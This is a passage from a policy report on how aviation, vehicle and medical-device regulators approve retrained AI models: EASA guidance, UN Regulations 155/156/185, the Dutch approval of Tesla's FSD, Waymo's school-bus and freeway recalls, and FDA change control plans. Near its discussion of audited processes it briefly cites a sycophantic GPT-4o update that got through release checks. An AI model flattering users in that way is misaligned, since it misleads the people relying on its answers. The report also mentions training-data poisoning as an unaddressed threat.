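The Concept Paper is guidance, and EASA is still turning it into formal requirements. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, includes the regulation on initial airworthiness, which separates minor from major changes. Whether a retrained model counts as a minor or major change may therefore depend on the second proposal.

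Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

The proposal keeps the ban on learning in service. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that certified systems may not learn continuously during operation, and that new models must go through "controlled and documented change processes". In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate without a human present. Covering reinforcement learning doesn't require permission to learn in flight, because a company can train a system in a simulator and freeze the result.

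Pilots may also object to fleet learning because of how it uses their data. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that manufacturers must not pool pilots' data for commercial purposes. It wants any use of the data to require pilots' collective consent and to stay within the scope of the system originally certified. Training a successor system on data from many airlines could conflict with both conditions. An aircraft manufacturer might have to negotiate with airlines and unions, whereas a carmaker can ask each owner for permission.

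### The missing standard

ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983, would give companies a recognised way to show that a learned component is acceptable. The two standards bodies behind it, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, describes the draft as covering non-adaptive models trained on labelled data, up to level C. Once deployed, such a model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

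For aircraft, this matches EASA's limit. For ground-based air traffic control equipment, which uses different scales, the draft accepts one level that EASA's Issue 02 excludes.

The first edition of the standard doesn't cover information security, so it has no guidance on defending training data against poisoning. EUROCAE plans to assess security separately. It also plans to study what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

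The committee had aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but the first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. After seven years of work, the committee has not yet published a standard, even for frozen models of moderate criticality.

### NASA's flights with a network that learned

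NASA tested on-unit adaptation on a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s, in a project called the Intelligent Flight Control System. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. An earlier stage of the project used networks trained on the ground. In the later one, the network learned during the flight:

1. The pilot moved the stick, and a reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond.
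2. Sensors measured how the aircraft actually responded.
3. The network adjusted its weights to reduce the difference, and added a correction to the commands sent to the control surfaces.

As a precaution, in one set of the project's flights a learning network estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic behaviour without affecting its controls, much like a car's shadow mode. For the later tests, engineers simulated damage in software, for example by holding one half of the horizontal tail still, so that the pilot could cancel the failure at once. They also limited the network's corrections, and the pilot could return to the F-15's conventional control system.

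John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported the results of the stuck-tail tests in 2007. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the adaptation. The adaptation generally improved the pitch response but tended to cause a rolling oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. The network and the pilot were adapting at the same time, and testing either alone would not have shown how they behaved together.

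The flights also showed why a learning controller is hard to verify. Testers can examine the network before take-off, but its later weights depend on everything that happens in the flight, and far too many versions are possible to test them all. Proofs can show that the learning settles down, but only under assumptions about sensors, delays and disturbances that may not hold in a real aircraft. Engineers can calculate how much extra delay or overreaction a fixed controller tolerates before the aircraft oscillates, but they had no equally accepted measure for a controller that keeps changing.

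In 2008, Stephen Jacklin of NASA listed what certification still lacked, including an agreed process, ways to establish whether the learning is stable and how fast it converges, and measures of performance in abnormal flight. NASA researchers also built a tool that estimated during flight how uncertain the network's output was. The tool could warn that the network had learned little about the current conditions, but low uncertainty did not prove that the output was safe.

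The F-15 flights are good evidence that a team can safely test a learning controller when fixed limits, a conventional backup and a trained pilot protect it, but not that the learning can be trusted without those protections. The flights also involved only one aircraft, which adapted to its own simulated damage and passed nothing on to other aircraft.

### Whether the approval process is too slow

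Critics of slow approval are right that delay can lead to deaths. In the earlier robotaxi example, a defect that causes one failure per million miles would lead to about 11 failures if the operator removed it within two weeks, and about 146 if removal took six months.

Airliners already crash so rarely that delaying a safety update leads to few extra accidents. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights. At that rate, a fleet of 6,000 aircraft each making four flights a day would have one fatal accident about every 242 days. An update that prevented a tenth of these would prevent one every 6.6 years, so delaying it by six months would lead to about 0.08 extra accidents on average. Skipping six months of assurance would therefore do more harm than good if the faults it would have found caused more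 than 0.08 accidents on average. A young robotaxi service has more to gain from each update, so the same calculation can favour releasing updates sooner.

The low accident rate doesn't prove that the approval process for changes works well, because pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation also contribute to it. The approval process also failed to stop L104 and the original 737 MAX software from entering service. But the record does show that a fleet can operate very safely with slow updates, which weakens the argument that it has to update constantly to be safe.

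How much the process could speed up depends on the function. Authorities use rough targets for how rarely aircraft system failures of each severity may occur. They don't assign failure rates to software itself, but the targets indicate how much flying it would take to demonstrate them directly. The next table uses the earlier formula for 95% confidence when no failures have occurred, and assumes each of the 6,000 aircraft flies 10 hours a day.

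| Severity | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 6,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 days |
| Hazardous (level B) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 500 days |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 137 years |

Excluding levels A and B is therefore reasonable for a fleet that wants to retrain. At level C, a large fleet could gather direct evidence about each release within days, using shadow mode for functions whose answers engineers can check afterwards. Reviews and paperwork would cause much of the remaining delay, but automated testing and the proportional methods the FAA asks for could shorten them. At level A, no realistic amount of flying would provide enough evidence, and a new release would start again from zero. The evidence would have to come from analysing the design, which engineers can't yet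 do for a large neural network.

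## How vehicle type approval covers later updates

Car regulators have made a different compromise from aviation regulators. They approve a design before sale and also audit how the maker prepares updates, so some later versions can be released without a new examination.

The approval before sale is called *type approval* and, like an aircraft's type certificate, covers every copy of the design. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries in Europe and elsewhere recognise each other's approvals. For decades, this system mostly didn't need to cover changes after sale, because a car's controls rarely changed after registration until over-the-air updates arrived. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that an update affecting a registered car's approval would need an extended or new approval, and that national registration laws would also have to allow the update.

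The main UN response is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where countries negotiate these rules. It took effect on 22 January 2021. The software company itemis notes that the regulation also covers updates that a workshop installs by cable.

### The audited system and the identifier

Before a car type can get approval under Regulation 156, its maker needs a certificate for its *software update management system*, meaning the company's procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. The authority audits these procedures. The certificate lasts at most three years, according to Intecs Solutions (2021).

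The maker also gives the approved software an identifier, the *RXSWIN*. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software behind a steering approval under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. According to the testing company UL, an inspector can read the identifier from the car. The maker must be able to show which software versions it covers.

Two cars with the same RXSWIN can run different models, because the maker has to change the number only when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker decides that a retrained model needs neither, the number stays the same. The maker's register must list the software each number covers before and after every update, so an authority can find the difference there, but not by reading the number from the car.

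### One model update, step by step

Suppose a carmaker has retrained its driver-assistance model on recordings of lane closures and wants to send it to 100,000 registered cars.

1. Engineers list the software that will change, the cars that will receive it and the other systems that depend on it. They check that the new model works with every combination of hardware and software in those cars.
2. They identify the approvals that the update touches. Driver assistance falls under UN Regulation 171. If the emergency brakes use the same perception network, the update touches their approval too.
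3. For each approval, they decide whether the update changes anything in the approval documents, makes the old test results invalid, or adds, alters or disables a function.
4. If it does, the maker applies for an extension, and the authority can require new tests. If it doesn't, the maker records its reasons and continues without asking.
5. The maker protects the update against tampering and tells owners what will change. If installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

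For a neural network, step 3 has the same problem as aviation's change impact analysis. On a strict reading, retraining invalidates the old test results, so every retrained release needs an extension. On a looser reading, the approval covers functions, and the old results still count if the new model performs those functions at least as well.

| Update | Effect on the approval | Route |
|---|---|---|
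| New icons on the music screen | None | Maker's own record |
| Retrained model, same functions and ODD | Open to dispute | Extension on the strict reading, maker's record on the looser one |
| Retrained model that handles lane closures the documents excluded | Alters a function | Extension |
| Model that keeps learning in the car | No fixed version to assess | No established route |

OICA, the carmakers' association, once supported the strict reading. At a September 2022 meeting of GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, OICA's expert agreed that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union added that such software would have to be frozen and tested first. Both statements appear in the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

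In practice, the manufacturer makes the first decision in step 3. An engineer who is too optimistic about a release can decide not to submit it to the authority without hiding anything, because the reasons are recorded in a file that an auditor may read a year later or never.

Countries are still working out how extensions apply to cars already on the road. According to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a May 2026 proposal would let makers seek approvals that distinguish software for registered cars from software for new ones. It would also clarify that a maker can extend an approval to update cars it no longer produces.

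Germany and industry groups also disagree about whether the same authority should certify a maker's management system and approve its vehicles. Germany reported a case in which two authorities had split these tasks, which made assessment and enforcement difficult, and it proposed that one authority do both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry groups replied in September 2026 that makers who work with several authorities would then need two or three approvals of the same system. Both concerns are reasonable, but an authority that relies on another country's audit has little basis for judging the decisions made in step 3.

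### Whether cybersecurity rules reach the training data

UN Regulation 155 sets requirements for cybersecurity similar to those Regulation 156 sets for updates. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes both. Under Regulation 155, the maker must have a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and keep monitoring for attacks after sale.

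An annex lists threats that the maker must consider, including attacks on the back-end servers that support cars in the field, for example by employees who abuse their access. On a natural reading, the annex also covers an intruder who alters recordings on those servers or replaces a release before the cars download it.

The annex doesn't mention training data or poisoning. A maker could argue that a separate training cluster with no connection to cars is outside the annex's scope, although poisoned data stored there would still affect the cars through the next release. The regulation also offers little protection against staged roadside scenes.

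### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted rules for self-driving cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object to the new regulation, No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

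A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries that might not use type approval, such as the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory decides through its national process whether to adopt all or part of it.

The new rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that they rely more on three other elements than on pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026):

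- The maker needs a *safety management system*, which covers the whole life of the automated driving system. UN News (2026) confirms that this system must be audited, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company.
- The maker must submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
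- After deployment, the maker has to monitor the cars and report serious events. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes "critical" from "significant" occurrences.

The draft global text required the system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that nobody has defined how to measure this and that the reporting thresholds would include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Reports of minor events can still be useful early evidence about a release.

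### Retraining and learning in service

Regulation 185 does not specify how large a change must be before an authority reviews the system again. The work list for a second phase of drafting includes "system updates and thresholds", "software parameter adaptation" and end-to-end AI. Software parameter adaptation may include on-unit adaptation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA had identified on-unit adaptation as an unresolved issue by early 2021, when an expert distinguished learning in individual vehicles from learning at fleet level. The drafting group plans to meet in The Hague from 7 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its proposed mandate sets a target of January 2028 for intermediate drafts and a deadline of January 2029 for final ones.

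In October 2026 the Netherlands made the most far-reaching proposal, which was to add an audited *AI management system* covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates. This would settle the dispute over step 3 in favour of the looser reading, although the carmakers' expert had backed the strict one four years earlier.

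The proposal's strength is that a data audit would examine the part of the loop that Regulation 155 doesn't mention. An auditor could ask how the maker samples quiet errors, or how it would find every release trained on a compromised car's recordings. But the authority would give up a check on the finished model, and good data management doesn't guarantee a good model.

Japan raised a different problem the same month. In an end-to-end system, one AI model does everything from perception to decisions, so failures are hard to reproduce or explain. But under guidance proposed in SAE's *ADS* (2026), a maker whose system helped to cause a collision during approval testing would have to explain the root cause and show that it had been addressed. For a large network, the maker might only be able to show that the retrained version no longer fails in the same situation.

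### The EU's earlier rules for driverless vehicles

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. The European Commission has since amended it, and the current version dates from 24 March 2026.

The original text already had most of the elements of Regulation 185, including a safety management system, manufacturer documents showing freedom from unreasonable risk, and in-service reports. It also has an identifier modelled on the RXSWIN. Its narrower use cases make the safety argument easier, because a shuttle on one route meets far fewer kinds of junction than a car that may drive anywhere.

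The EU and UN benchmarks also differ. The EU text defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because the comparison is of overall risk, a retrained release could fail in some cases that the previous release handled and still comply if it fixed more serious failures. The EU definition doesn't specify how good the human driver is, whereas the UN's "competent and careful" driver excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average risk of human driving.

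### The Dutch approval of Tesla's software

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for use in the Netherlands. Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) reported that RDW had notified the European Commission that it planned to seek EU-wide approval, which requires a majority vote of the member states.

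RDW's examination took more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it included over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. RDW's own experts also checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. Using European data avoided one problem with Tesla's nearly 2 billion miles from 2025, because RDW does not consider the American and European versions comparable.

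After approval, the rules require Tesla to report on the system's performance at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). RDW has temporarily increased the frequency to once a month. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents", a term that RDW's explanation doesn't define. Even if nobody died, this is weak evidence about the system's death rate. At the death rate for American drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.16, so there would be an 85% chance of none. The cars also had human supervisors, who may have prevented crashes by intervening.

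RDW's safety claim has become more modest. In April it described the system as safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly, but in June it said only that the system was at least as safe. Between those statements, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) questioned the approval in a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), arguing that the system's functions appear to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171.

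Neither of RDW's explanations describes how it handles each later release, and RDW withholds some information about approvals, citing commercial confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't tell which updates have needed an extension, or whether the monthly reports separate one version from another. If the reports combine versions, a bad release could go unnoticed in the average, as in the airbag example with Waymo's figures.

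### Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company that has to ensure the car still drives safely and legally after any update. If it fails, the government can fine the company, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act contains no list of updates that need advance permission and leaves much of the detail to later regulations. Its safety benchmark resembles the UN's. Before the Act, a joint report from the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission also considered "safer than the average human driver" as a standard, and some respondents thought all the proposed standards were too low.

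China relies more on approval before release. On 25 February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on vehicle admission, recalls and over-the-air updates (described in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*). Carz (2025) reports that carmakers need approval for updates that change how driving systems behave, while emergency patches go through recall procedures. A retrained driving model would normally need approval.

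Draft rules from August 2025 would also bar companies from sending over-the-air updates without first filing them with the authorities, and from using updates to conceal defects, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. Filing informs the authority before an update is released but, unlike approval, doesn't let it stop the release.

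China is also tightening its product rules. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that a mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, a mandatory standard for more automated systems follows on 1 July 2027. The guide also lists six draft documents on AI in vehicles, published for comment in November 2026, including one on testing end-to-end systems.

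### When an audited process releases a bad version

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that process regulation "does not establish a safety performance floor", because its results depend on the subjective judgment of the people who run the process, and outside reviewers can't remove that subjectivity. The Alliance has an interest in this argument because its members prefer the American system, in which makers certify their own cars, but the argument is correct. OpenAI's release process let the sycophantic GPT-4o update through, and CrowdStrike's validation tool approved the company's faulty file.

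To estimate roughly what an auditor could learn from a maker's record, suppose the maker prepares one release a month and a tenth of its candidates are harmful. A good process stops 95% of the harmful candidates, while a mediocre process stops half.

| | Good process | Mediocre process |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful release in a given month | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance of a year without one | 94% | 54% |
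| Chance of three years without one | 83% | 16% |

After a year, even the mediocre process is more likely than not to have had no harmful releases. A certificate lasts at most three years, and a record of that length distinguishes the good process from the mediocre one much better, provided someone recognises a harmful release when it happens. Twenty makers with the good process would still send out about one harmful release a year in total.

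Examining every release as thoroughly as RDW examined Tesla's would not solve this. A maker with monthly releases would have 18 newer versions by the time the authority finished with the first. Nor would such an examination rule out rare errors. A system that passed 1,000 independent test runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 0.3% per run. A shorter set of tests for each release would be more practical, especially if the authority kept the scenarios secret so that developers couldn't train on them. It would catch the more obvious failures introduced by an update before the update reached the fleet.

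Monitoring can catch some of the rest. Tesla's Dutch fleet drove roughly 10 million kilometres a month. If a type of incident normally happens once per million kilometres and a new release triples the rate, a monthly report would show about 30 incidents instead of 10. The increase would be obvious, but by then the release might have been on the road for weeks. A tripled death rate would probably go unnoticed, because the fleet would average well under one death a month even at the higher rate.

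Near misses could give an earlier warning. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that tested safety indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, time to collision scored 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. The records came from human drivers, so a maker would have to check that the indicators also work for its own system, and repeat the check after a retraining that changes how the car keeps its distance.

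Regulation 156 doesn't require staged release, so a maker with a valid certificate can send a retrained model to every car at once. The authority can restrict or withdraw the approval, but this helps only after the harm has begun.

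## How the United States corrects vehicle software by recall

In the United States, federal regulators mostly act on vehicle software after it is on the road. Under *self-certification*, a maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and sells them without prior approval. Updates don't need approval either, so a company that retrains a driving model may install it on every car the next day. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA therefore relies on its power over defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not they breach a standard.

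### Recalls, evaluations and queries

A maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge. When the repair is an update, this is called a *software recall*, and the cars don't have to go to a garage. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it has no other owners to notify. It has filed some of its recalls after every car already had the update.

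NHTSA can also start an investigation itself. In a *preliminary evaluation*, its investigators collect reports of a possible defect and question the maker. They can then close the case or move to a more detailed engineering analysis. In a *recall query*, they examine an earlier recall, for example to find out whether the remedy works.

The manufacturer initially decides whether a remedy works, and NHTSA doesn't approve it before release. If the agency later disagrees, it can press for a new or wider recall and, after a hearing, order one. Its early checks mostly cover paperwork. When Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May 2026 because they could drive into standing water, NHTSA told the company to amend its report, which didn't yet describe a final remedy.

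### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had one incident on file but thought earlier ones were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

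In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to one software release. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The 20 August release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path.

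So the update broke a case that had worked before, in a way that testing components separately could miss. The feature for priority vehicles had been harmless in this situation while it used the old predictions, and the new predictions may even have been better on average.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter of 5 November that updates were already in place. The district counted five incidents between that letter and its reply of 20 November. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, since the rollout began on the day the letter went out.

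The district wanted Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. Later that month Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, though it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them had received the update more than three weeks earlier, so the recall itself changed nothing on the cars.

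By mid-January 2026, Austin had counted 24 violations, five more than in November, with the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining that incident and another from 14 January. It intends to determine a probable cause and make recommendations, but it can't order a recall.

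On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the recall fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

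### What a majority after the fix can mean

That majority does not prove that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. NHTSA keeps the total incident count confidential, but if it were 50, with 20 before the fix and 30 after, the weekly rate after the fix would depend on when those 30 happened.

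| Period | School weeks | Incidents | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September to 17 November 2025 | 9 | 20 | 2.2 |
| After the fix, if spread over the whole year | about 36 | 30 | 0.8 |
| After the fix, if all before March 2026 | about 12 | 30 | 2.5 |

If the incidents were spread over the year, the weekly rate fell by more than 60%, and the rate per mile fell further because the fleet's mileage grew. If they all happened before March, the November update had no effect, and some later change may have solved the problem. Waymo's reply fits this second reading fairly well. But citations are a poor measure of how the cars behave. The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault led to no citation, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

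The later incidents may also have had a different cause. Waymo defined the defect narrowly, as a car that slows or stops for a bus and then moves off too early because its software classifies it as blocking someone. The fix could have removed that behaviour while cars kept passing buses for other reasons. NHTSA would then have to decide whether the recall was too narrow, even though the fix worked as Waymo intended.

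### Closed freeway lanes, twice

After the construction-zone events of 2026, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a repair. It limited freeway driving after the April events until it had improved how the cars and their operators dealt with closures. It limited freeway driving again after the May events.

Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in its first filing on this recall, dated 17 June, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July, also published by NHTSA. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when the software detects that the car may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that enters one. The recalled software dates back to March 2022, so a rollback was not an obvious option, though it might have been for the school bus fault.

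Waymo's cars again drove in closed freeway lanes that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy and said that the incidents had involved no injuries or crashes.

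| Waymo recall | Vehicles | First measure | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Update, with service continuing | Complete on 17 November 2025, now under query |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Weather limits and new maps | Not ready when Waymo filed |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions | Complete on 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Not ready in late November |

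Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer and a collision occurred. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, so this recall too came after the repair.

The autumn incidents are evidence that the June remedy didn't cover every closure the cars would meet, but they don't show that it was useless. Waymo listed 13 events in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell. The situations also differed. One car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing all the traffic behind them, which is a very different problem from failing to recognise a row of cones. The November recall also covers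 Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall didn't.

### Missing from the filings

The school bus filing is the most informative of these documents, but it doesn't show whether a learned component was at fault. Waymo wrote only that it had changed the "method" of prediction, which could mean a retrained network, a new kind of network or new hand-written code. Retraining is plausible because developers often use neural networks to predict what other road users will do. The feature for priority vehicles could be a rule or a learned preference. As in the freeway filing, Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The case is good evidence that an update can break safe behaviour across a fleet, but it doesn't prove that fleet learning was at fault.

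Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Here too the cause could be a perception network trained on few examples of smoke, but it could equally be smoke blocking a sensor, or a rule for handling conflicting sensor readings.

Waymo describes its testing of the school bus fix only as "successful validation", and it describes no testing in its freeway filing. To judge either remedy, an outsider would need to know how many encounters Waymo simulated or staged, whether engineers kept some of them out of training, and which cases the software handled correctly before the update but not after. NHTSA can demand such records in an investigation, but it doesn't ask for them on its recall form.

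These gaps matter because rules and learned behaviour fail in different ways. A hand-written rule that the car must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights applies to every bus whose lights the car recognises. A network retrained to fix the same fault has to infer the rule from examples. If most of them show a full-size bus from behind, the network may still get it wrong when the car approaches a short bus from a side street. Both repairs would pass a test that repeats the recorded incidents.

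### Fast repair, late evidence

Speed is a serious argument for recall. Waymo had the school bus fix on every affected car 56 days after the first known event and 18 days after deciding to deploy it. The Dutch authority spent more than 18 months examining Tesla's software. If Waymo had needed a comparable examination for each update, the faulty release would have stayed on the road much longer, unless the company had suspended its service. A recall also leaves a public record. Anyone can look up which Waymo release introduced the school bus fault, but the Dutch authority publishes nothing similar about Tesla's later versions.

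The drawback is that much of the evidence comes from public roads, in this case roads where children were getting off buses. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without an error, by the formula for failure-free miles applied to encounters. If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses a day (an invented figure), that would take six school weeks. Waymo began installing the fix six days after approving it, so its confidence at that point had to rest on simulation, replayed logs or closed-track tests, which the filing leaves out.

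The query also came late for a fleet with frequent releases. NHTSA opened it 354 days after Waymo finished installing the fix. By then Waymo had probably replaced that software many times, so the investigators may reach a firm conclusion about a version that no car still runs. They can ask Waymo for data on each later release, but nothing in the recall system requires a company to keep proving that an old fault hasn't returned. The American system compares well with Europe's at repairing known faults, but it is much weaker at finding out whether the repair worked.

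### Proposals for earlier evidence

American regulators and legislators have proposed asking for evidence sooner. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a national programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and safety management. Participation would be voluntary, so a company with weak evidence could stay out. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the House in February, would require a safety case for automated vehicles and limit the states' power to set their own performance rules. NHTSA has also asked for comments on the UN's global text on automated driving, which relies on a safety case too. None of the three currently obliges a company to tell NHTSA about a retrained model before it reaches the fleet.

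In California, a company needs the DMV's permission to deploy driverless cars and again to extend their operational design domain (ODD), for instance to freeways or a new city. Retraining a model for the same ODD doesn't normally require a new permit. In April 2025, the DMV proposed stricter rules that would require applicants to submit a safety case. How much these rules would affect a learning fleet depends largely on whether the company must revise its safety case with each release or only when it wants to drive somewhere new.

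Permits also let the state restrict driving more quickly than recall does. After the incidents of 9 November 2026, California took roughly a week to end Waymo's freeway driving in the state, without first having to establish what was wrong with the software.

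## How medical device law and the EU AI Act approve changes in advance

American car regulators usually see a retrained model only after it is on the road. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve retraining before the manufacturer has collected the data for it. The manufacturer writes a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the planned changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then release updates that follow it without further permission.

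### The legal basis and the three parts

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which usually includes retraining a diagnostic model. The FDA proposed change control plans as an alternative in 2019, and Congress added them to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C in December 2022.

Many devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the *predicate*. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires these devices to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak model cleared by promising to improve it later. They must also remain substantially equivalent to their predicates.

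The U.S. Code also bars applicants from using a version changed under a plan as their predicate. Otherwise, a company could get clearance by showing that its device matches another company's retrained version, which the FDA had never examined. A changed version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current issue, from FDA (2025), keeps the same three parts:

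- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often updates will come, and whether all devices will get the same one.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks and deliver the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests control those risks.

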